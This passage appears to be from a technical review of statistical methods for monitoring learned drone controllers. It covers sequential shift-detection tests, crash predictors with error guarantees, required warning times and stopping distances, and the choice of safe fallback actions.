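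The guarantee still depends on the conditions that apply to the limits on the crash rate. The engineer must also choose the number of flights in advance, and the cost must mean the same thing in both settings. Farid and colleagues suggest that a drone could measure its clearance from the smallest reading of its depth sensor. But if a stereo camera fails to detect a wire, it also can't measure how close the drone came to it, so a near miss can count as a perfect flight.

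### Checking after every flight

An operator would rather check the results after every flight than wait for a fixed number of flights. With an ordinary test, checking this often causes too many false alarms, because each check is another chance for the results to cross the threshold by bad luck. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) showed this in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, using simulated yes-or-no results. They computed an ordinary lower limit on the average, designed to be wrong 10% of the time, and at any single sample size it was wrong about that often. When they recomputed it as the data came in, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon rose well above 10%.

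Splitting the permitted error among all the looks restores the guarantee but makes the test much weaker. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use a lower limit L_t that holds at all times at once, called a confidence sequence. They compute an upper limit U on the cost in the original conditions, then update L_t after every result. The alarm sounds when

L_t > U + ε_tol

where ε_tol is the increase in cost that the operator is willing to tolerate. The probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below the chosen level, even if the monitoring never stops. A drone operator could use the bound B as U. The tolerance also gives the operator the margin that the definition of Farid and colleagues lacks.

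In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean handwritten digits and then fed it altered ones. Among a small shift in the digit's position, blur, and a zigzag across the image, only the shift in position consistently harmed the network's accuracy enough to cause an alarm, although people would probably find it the least disturbing of the three.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use a form of the test that an operator could run on a pocket calculator. It works like the imaginary betting account that Chen and Weng use to measure average performance, but with a single account that bets on the cost being too high. The account starts at M_0 = 1, and after each flight with cost z_t it becomes

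M_t = M_(t−1) × (1 + λ_t × (z_t − ε))

Here ε is the highest acceptable expected cost, and λ_t is the stake, which the operator sets before the flight at a value between 0 and 1/ε. As before, the alarm sounds when the balance reaches 20, which corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 5% whatever the stakes. For a false-alarm rate of δ, the threshold is 1/δ.

The table shows an invented example with ε = 0.2 and a constant stake of 2.

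| Flight | Cost | Multiply by | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.6 | 4.12 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 7.41 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 14.8 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 35.6 |

The alarm comes after the seventh flight. The average cost of the seven flights is 0.61. With a cost bound of 0.2 and seven flights planned in advance, the fixed test of Farid and colleagues would give an upper limit of 9% on the p-value and would not raise an alarm.

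The gain depends on how much the costs vary. If every flight either crashes or stays well clear, the best constant stake reduces the typical number of flights needed for excesses of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 from 17, 38 and 150 to about 14, 30 and 113. If the costs vary little, the gain is much larger. For example, if ε is 0.222 and every flight has a cost of 0.422, the excess is 0.2. With a stake of 3, each flight multiplies the account by 1.6, and the account passes 20 after seven flights instead of 38.

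Nobody knows the best stake in advance, but a rule can estimate it from earlier flights. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, take the estimate from simulators instead, which gives a sensible stake from the first real trial. Their formula, adapted to this test, is

λ = κ × (m − ε) / (v + (m − ε)²)

where m and v are the mean and variance of the simulated costs, and κ is a number up to 1 that makes the bets more cautious. Suppose an engineer fears wind, and simulated windy flights have a mean cost of 0.5 and a variance of 0.1. With ε = 0.2 and κ = 1, the stake is 0.3 / (0.1 + 0.09), or about 1.6. If the simulated wind is wrong, the alarm will probably just come later.

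Betting in the other direction can show that flights are safe. In this version, which Timans and colleagues describe for stable conditions, the account grows when costs are below ε. If ε = 0.2 and every flight has a cost of 0, the account reaches 20 after 14 flights at the largest permitted stake. A single crash at that stake would empty the account, so a sensible operator would bet less and need more flights.

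### Shifts that begin after months of good flights

A long run of good flights can delay the detection of a new problem. In the example with a stake of 2, each flight with a cost of 0 multiplies the account by 0.6. After 20 such flights, the account is at about 0.00004, and it would take 14 crashes in a row to reach 20.

The confidence sequence of Podkopaev and Ramdas has a milder form of the same problem. It allows conditions to drift, which suits a drone whose battery ages, but it tracks the average expected cost since monitoring began. If the expected cost is 0.15 for the first 100 flights and 0.65 after that, it takes 12 bad flights for this average to rise by more than 0.05, even without allowing for uncertainty.

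Podkopaev and Ramdas describe one remedy, which is to start a new test at every flight and raise the alarm when any test does. The newest tests have no earlier good flights to offset new crashes. The guarantee is weaker, however, because it covers only the average time to a false alarm, which is at least 1/δ flights if each test has an error level of δ. At 5%, that could mean a false alarm every 20 flights on average. At 0.1%, the average would be at least 1,000 flights, but an account betting with a stake of 2 would need eight crashes in a row instead of four to reach its higher threshold.

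*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies a related method to harmful shifts and shows that it detects larger increases in loss sooner on average. The method therefore quickly detects a fault that makes most flights fail, but may take months to detect one that adds a few centimetres of error.

### Without waiting for bad flights

The most serious objection to detecting shift from a drone's costs is that something has to go wrong first. Farid and colleagues raise this objection and propose detecting shift from predicted costs as future work. They also list an extension to environments that arrive one at a time, which the sequential tests provide.

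Checking after every flight removes part of the problem, because the operator can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. A graded cost removes more of it. With a threshold radius of 300 mm, a pass at about 17 cm has a cost of 0.422. In the example above with a stake of 3, seven such passes in a row raise the alarm without a collision. If the cost counted only crashes, all seven flights would have a cost of zero. An operator who wants early warnings should therefore choose a radius large enough to include near misses, and use the same radius when measuring the cost in simulation.

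*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that doesn't need true errors after deployment. A second model is trained to predict the first model's errors. The method then sets a threshold that separates large predicted errors from small ones, and monitors how often the predictions exceed it. The predictions don't have to be accurate, as long as they tend to be higher when the true error is higher. On four tabular datasets, including house prices and bicycle hire, the second model explained less than 30% of the variation in the errors. The thresholds still caught between 40% and 90% of the large errors, and most of the cases they flagged were large errors.

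This method's false-alarm guarantee assumes that the share of cases the second model flags despite a small error does not rise after deployment. Amoukou and colleagues found only slight violations of this assumption in their data. On a drone, moving from simulated to real images could violate it badly, since holes in the depth image might raise the predicted cost of harmless flights. A cost predictor that sees only images would also miss a crosswind, which the Princeton test detected.

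Measuring a few flights accurately protects against such errors. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) corrects the average of many predicted error values with a few true ones, much as Badithela and colleagues correct simulated scores with real trials. The false-alarm guarantee holds even if the predictions are poor, but the method needs some true error values in every round of monitoring. In a warehouse, the onboard camera could estimate the clearance on every flight, while fixed cameras measured it accurately on a few flights a week. If the drone kept passing close to a wire that its own camera missed, the fixed cameras' measurements could reveal the problem.

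All these tests update at most once per flight or batch of results, which is too late for a drone that is about to hit something. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) applies the betting method within a single run. A barrier certificate is a function of the robot's state that serves as evidence of safety, provided that its expected next value is never higher than its current one. At every step, the monitor checks this condition against the observed motion and bets that it has failed. When the account reaches 1/α, the system can trigger an intervention chosen in advance, and the false-alarm rate is at most α for the whole run. Successive steps may depend on one another, because the expected next value takes into account everything that has happened so far. The test can work without any crashes, but it requires a certificate, and if the certificate leaves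 out an obstacle, the drone can fly into it while the condition still holds.

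## Predicting a crash and acting in time

Comparing performance across whole flights helps an operator decide whether to ground a drone, but it can't prevent a crash during the current flight. For that, the drone needs a failure predictor, a second model that receives the sensor readings during flight and raises an alarm while there is still time to stop. It also needs a fallback, an action to take after the alarm. Even a correct prediction doesn't help if it comes too late or if the fallback is dangerous.

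### A predictor that uses four depth images

Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, trained a crash predictor for the Parrot Swing, the drone that the same Princeton group used to test its cost-based detectors. Twenty times a second, a neural network takes in the last four depth images and outputs one score for a crash and one for no crash. As soon as the crash score is higher, the drone stops and lands. The network needs only the images, so engineers can add it to a policy without knowing how the policy works.

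The drone takes about half a second to stop, which is ten images at this rate. The network therefore has to predict a crash at least ten images ahead.

To train the crash predictor, the researchers flew the policy through simulated obstacle courses and recorded the images and outcome of each flight. They used 10,000 courses to train the prior and another 10,000 for the posterior, as they did for their PAC-Bayes bound on cost. For the predictor, the bound limits the share of flights it misjudges, either by missing a crash or by raising an alarm in a flight that would have been safe. The method treats each flight as one result, so only the flights have to be independent.

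In the standard setting, the researchers placed obstacles at random and the policy chose among mostly straight paths. In a second setting, they hid extra obstacles behind the visible ones and the policy chose a curved path from the first image alone, so it often hit obstacles it could not have seen. They wanted many crashes because a predictor is hard to test on a policy that rarely fails.

| | Standard | Hidden obstacles |
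|---|---|---|
| Policy's crash rate in simulation | 25.3% | 51.4% |
| Bound on the predictor's error | 12.8% | 15.4% |
| Predictor's error in simulation | 10.1% | 12.5% |
| Real flights | 15 | 15 |
| Crashes predicted | 2 | 9 |
| Crashes missed | 0 | 0 |
| False alarms | 1 | 2 |
| Safe flights with no alarm | 12 | 4 |
| Predictor's error in real flight | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Whenever the predictor stopped a real flight, the researchers flew the same course again without it to find out whether the drone would have crashed.

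All 11 real crashes set off the alarm in time. By the formula for a clean record, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/11) = 0.24

A predictor that misses almost one crash in four could therefore have produced this result. For the standard setting alone, which had two crashes, the miss rate could be as high as 78%. The flights also could not have revealed a moderate violation of either error bound, because one misjudged flight in 15 is compatible with a true error of up to 28%, and two in 15 with up to 36%.

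Showing with 95% confidence that the predictor misses at most 5% of crashes would take 59 crashes without a miss. Virtual obstacles could have provided these crashes safely, because the predictor ran on computed depth images.

### Missed crashes against false alarms

When crashes are rare, the predictor that misjudges the fewest flights can be useless. Farid and colleagues show this with an example. Let o be the part of the danger the drone can observe and ε the part it can't, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The flight fails if o + ε is at least 1, which happens 12.5% of the time. Whatever the value of o, the chance of failure is never above 50%, so the predictor with the fewest errors never raises an alarm. The table compares this predictor with one that raises an alarm whenever o is at least 0.5.

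| Predictor | Crashes missed | Safe flights with an alarm | All flights misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never raises an alarm | 100% | 0% | 12.5% |
| Alarm if o is at least 0.5 | 25% | 18% | 18.8% |

The second predictor is wrong more often, but anyone would rather fly with it. The remedy is to train on a weighted error:

(1 − λ) × miss rate + λ × false-alarm rate

With λ = 0.3, the silent predictor scores 0.70 and the other 0.23. The miss rate is a share of the flights that crash, and the false alarm rate is a share of the flights that don't, so misses affect the score even when crashes are rare. A smaller λ gives a predictor that misses fewer crashes and raises more false alarms. Farid and colleagues also derive a separate bound for each rate, and in simulation the actual rates stayed close to these bounds.

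Rare crashes still weaken those bounds. One term in them is roughly

(5/3) × √((1 − p) × ln(2/δ) / (N × p))

where p is the share of flights that crash, N is the number of training flights, and δ is the permitted chance that the bound is wrong. With N = 10,000, δ = 0.01 and a crash rate of 25%, the term is 0.07. If the policy crashes on one flight in 1,000, the term is 1.2, which makes the bound meaningless because no rate can exceed 1. Getting back to 0.07 would take about 3 million flights. The paper acknowledges that policies with a 99.9% success rate are a problem for the method, and these are the policies that a company would want to put into service.

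Conformal prediction, the counting method that sets a threshold from whole calibration flights, needs less data than the PAC-Bayes method because its margin of error shrinks in proportion to 1/N rather than 1/√N. But, as with the novelty thresholds, the conformal guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. When Farid and colleagues applied conformal prediction to their small example with a target of 5%, the predictors met the target on average, but many individual ones did not. The PAC-Bayes bound holds with high probability for the one data set the engineer has.

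They say it is difficult to reduce the share of bad conformal predictors, but for a single alarm threshold, recording more crashes is enough. By the calculation used earlier for false alarms, a threshold set to catch every one of 44 recorded crashes has less than a 1% chance of a true miss rate above 10%.

### Why the guarantee stops at the simulator

Like the group's bound on cost, the bounds of 12.8% and 15.4% are proved only for simulated flights. Farid and colleagues list out-of-distribution environments as future work.

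As in the cost experiment, recorded motion primitives and synthetic images kept the real flights similar to the simulation. With a real stereo camera, both the predictor and the policy would receive images with errors. A predictor trained in the same simulator also tends to share the gaps in the policy's training. If no training course contained glass, neither network has learned to treat it as an obstacle.

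In the paper's other experiment, a robot arm picked up mugs using a real camera on its wrist. The researchers tested predictors for three policies of different quality, with 30 real attempts each. For the middle policy, the predictor misjudged 4 of 30 attempts, or 13.3%, against a bound of 13.0%. The researchers suggest that the small number of trials or differences between simulated and real camera images could explain this. Since 13.0% of 30 attempts is 3.9, the excess is tiny, and chance is enough to explain it. Still, the result shows that the mathematics does not prevent the hardware error from exceeding the bound.

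An engineer can assign each misjudged real flight a loss of 1 and apply a betting test, which doesn't depend on the simulator's accuracy. But to find out whether an alarm was false, someone has to repeat the stopped flight without the predictor, which is acceptable only where a crash does no harm.

### How early the warning comes

In the Princeton paper's general definition of error, any alarm before the collision counts as a catch, even one that comes a single image earlier. Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, build the warning time into the guarantee. Their monitor is for test pilots, who fly aircraft whose exact properties are still unknown and have to know when to abandon a manoeuvre. It has three parts:

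1. A linear formula predicts the aircraft's motion 0.25 seconds ahead from its last three readings.
2. A score compares this prediction with simulated examples. It is the squared distance to the nearest unsafe example minus the squared distance to the nearest safe one, so a low score means danger.
3. Conformal prediction sets the alarm threshold so that the monitor misses at most a chosen share of unsafe flights, where a warning less than 0.25 seconds ahead counts as a miss.

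The researchers simulated aircraft with randomly varied properties until they had 50 runs in which the sideways acceleration exceeded 0.5 g. To keep the miss rate at or below 5%, the threshold must catch 49 of these 50. In tests on 500 further simulated runs, the average miss rate stayed below the chosen limit. A simpler score, the predicted sideways acceleration, did at least as well, so the comparison with examples is mainly useful when nobody can write the safety limit as a formula. The guarantee applies to a real aircraft only if its properties are a typical draw from the simulated range, and the tests included no real flights.

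Monitors for robot arms often have more time. Agia describes Sentinel, which combines two detectors. Many arm policies plan several actions ahead and replan before carrying them all out, so successive plans overlap. The first detector catches erratic behaviour by adding up how much the overlapping parts disagree over the run, and it raises an alarm when the total is unusually high for a successful run. The second catches a robot that moves consistently but does the wrong thing. It sends a video of the run to a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images, and asks whether the robot is making progress.

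On a real robot that pushed a chair into place, the overlap check caught 8 of 10 failures and the video check caught 9. Together they caught all 10, with one false alarm in 10 successful runs. But the video model took 14 seconds on average to respond, and a drone flying at 5 m/s would travel 70 m in that time. Agia notes that Sentinel detects failures as they happen instead of predicting them. The overlap check might suit a drone policy that plans several commands ahead, if the drone's computer can generate a batch of alternative plans at every step.

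### How fast a drone can fly and still stop

How much warning a drone needs depends on its speed. Suppose that its depth camera detects obstacles up to 7 m away, that 0.2 seconds pass before braking begins, and that the drone brakes at 5 m/s². At speed v it travels 0.2v before braking and v²/(2 × 5) while braking, so the highest speed at which it can still stop satisfies

0.2v + v²/10 = 7, which gives v = 7.4 m/s

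At that speed, the alarm has to come 7 / 7.4 = 0.94 seconds before the expected collision, which is about 19 images at 20 images per second. Half a second of warning would be enough only up to 3 m/s. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| As above | 7.4 m/s |
| Drone must stop 0.5 m short | 7.1 m/s |
| Reaction takes 0.5 s | 6.2 m/s |
| Braking builds up and fades smoothly, with a peak of 5 m/s² | 6.2 m/s |
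| A person walks towards the drone at 1.5 m/s | 6.1 m/s |
| Camera detects a thin branch only at 3.5 m | 5.0 m/s |

The range in this calculation should be the distance at which the camera always detects an obstacle. *Simplex* designs, which back up a complex system with a simple one that engineers can verify, follow this rule. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) requires the stopping distance to be less than the guaranteed detection distance minus the distance the aircraft travels while the computer processes the image.

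Swerving can take less room than stopping. *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs* (2026) gives the time needed to move sideways a distance R at acceleration a as about 2√(R/a). For half a metre at 5 m/s², that is 0.63 seconds. With the same 0.2-second reaction time and 7 m range, the drone could approach a narrow obstacle at 7 / 0.83 = 8.4 m/s if the space beside it is free.

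The formula depends on an accurate measurement of the reaction time. *Aero-VPA* (Lee, 2026) proves that a drone obeying this kind of rule stops within the free space its camera has measured, but explains that the proof did not cover the drone in its experiments. The rule allowed at most 0.53 seconds for the reaction. The simulated drone took 0.24 seconds to begin responding to a new command, then approached the commanded speed gradually, with a lag of another 0.5 seconds.

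*NanoCockpit* (Cereda, Giusti and Palossi, 2026) tested a learned stopping alarm on a real drone weighing a few tens of grams. A network estimates the probability of an obstacle within 2 m, and the drone brakes when this probability crosses a threshold. The drone flew towards an obstacle from 4 m away, and a run succeeded if the drone stopped between 0.15 and 2 m from the obstacle. The paper compared 5 and 30 estimates a second. At 3 m/s, the drone covers 60 cm between estimates at the lower rate and 10 cm at the higher one.

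The thresholds came from 18 recorded approaches. At 5 estimates a second the best threshold was 0.05, because the drone had to brake at the faintest sign of an obstacle. At 30 estimates a second it was 0.30. A threshold that is too low makes the drone stop too early. The faster system did better as speed rose, but even at the top speed of 3 m/s it succeeded in only 60% of runs.

### Alarms that nothing can act on

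Braking requires the motors to have thrust to spare. *RAYA* (Mahajan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested flight without that spare thrust. A 35 g Crazyflie flew figure-eights in the wind of two fans, either with a 3 g attachment or with the command to one motor cut by 40%. A network predicted how close the drone would come to failure over the next moments, based on its height, tilt, rotation and remaining motor power.

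One version of the controller planned the flight as usual, then used the prediction to correct the command. It completed none of ten flights. In 93% of attempted corrections with the attachment and 98% with the weakened motor, no command within the motors' limits could have achieved the correction. RAYA uses the same kind of prediction while it plans, and follows the path less accurately to keep the drone level. It completed all ten flights, although the drone touched the floor once and recovered.

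The difference was much smaller in simulation, where RAYA survived 40.8% of 4,200 flights and the correcting version 34.5%. Most of the gain came at intermediate wind strengths, because every controller can handle a light wind and none survives the strongest. The hardware conditions probably fell in that range. The drone was following a known path without obstacles, so the result concerns loss of control, not collisions. But the same problem affects any predictor that triggers only when a crash is nearly certain.

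### Choosing the fallback

An alarm is worth obeying only if the fallback is less likely to crash than the policy would have been. In the Princeton flights, 11 of 14 alarms were correct, so almost any fallback was an improvement. A better policy changes this. Suppose that it crashes on 1% of flights, and that the predictor misses 10% of crashes and raises false alarms on 8% of safe flights. The share of alarms that precede a real crash is then

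0.009 / (0.009 + 0.079) = 10%

A fallback that crashes more than one time in ten would do more harm than good.

| Fallback | What it needs | When it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and hover | A working position or speed estimate, and battery power | The estimate has failed, or something is moving towards the drone |
| Land | Clear, firm ground below | Over people, traffic, water or fire |
| Hand over to a simpler controller | Its own inputs, such as a map, and enough thrust and space to recover | The fault also affects those inputs, or the handover comes in a hard manoeuvre |

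Stopping is safer if the drone has planned it in advance. The planner in *Rapid Quadrotor Navigation in Diverse Environments using an Onboard Depth Camera* (Lee, Rathod and colleagues, 2024) attaches a smooth stop within known free space to every manoeuvre. If the next planning step finds no safe path, the drone makes that stop. In 450 simulated flights through caves, sewers and industrial sites, it collided once. A competing planner collided more often, in many cases because its abrupt emergency stops made the drone unstable.

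In a real cave, however, the stop itself caused a crash. Air from the rotors stirred up dust, the downward camera tracked the moving particles as if they were the ground, and the drone followed its stopping path into the floor. The alarm was correct, but the fallback relied on a position estimate that the dust had corrupted. *REFLEX* (2026) describes a recovery policy for drones that have already hit something, when such estimates are often wrong. The policy uses no position, velocity, heading or altitude and only stabilises the aircraft. The drone can't hold its place, so it needs open space around it.

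A drone needs a fallback other than repeating old commands. In the forest flights reported in *Field evaluation and optimization of a lightweight autonomous lidar-based UAV system* (2025), the drone repeated its last valid commands whenever its controller failed to find a solution. When the failure lasted, these commands could steer it into nearby obstacles.

Handing over to another controller worked for Ward and colleagues' simulated cave drone, which switched when a normalizing flow indicated unfamiliar surroundings. Lee shows that such a controller can also cause crashes. The camera on Lee's drone has a 73-degree horizontal view, and the first version of the safety controller ignored what lay outside that view when moving the drone. In a pilot test, 10 of the 11 crashes happened while the safety controller was flying, mostly into obstacles beside or behind the camera.

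The improved version stores every obstacle point from the last 15 seconds, restricts movement outside the camera's view, and backs out along the path the drone has just flown. On 180 simulated forest missions, it cut the crash rate from 72.2% to 22.2% and raised the success rate from 21.1% to 52.2%. Missions that ran out of time rose from 2.8% to 23.3%. A timeout is better than a crash, but a drone that can't find a way forward still has to land. The drone flew at little more than 1 m/s, so the results don't extend to fast flight.

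Vision-language models could choose a landing place, but they are too slow to consult in an emergency. Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, therefore use one during normal flight to mark places in the camera image that match a description such as "empty, horizontal building roofs". The drone stores their coordinates. When a separate monitor raises the alarm, a fast planner computes a path to a stored place, avoiding regions where the objects in view resemble a known type of danger, such as heat or people nearby. The researchers tested the system in simulation and on a real quadrotor.

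The model sometimes marked places close to people or cars, so the later check matters. The check's accuracy depended heavily on which network compared the descriptions. On data from a real four-legged robot in a room under construction, the best of three networks had a balanced accuracy of 90% and the worst 66%, compared with 50% for guessing.
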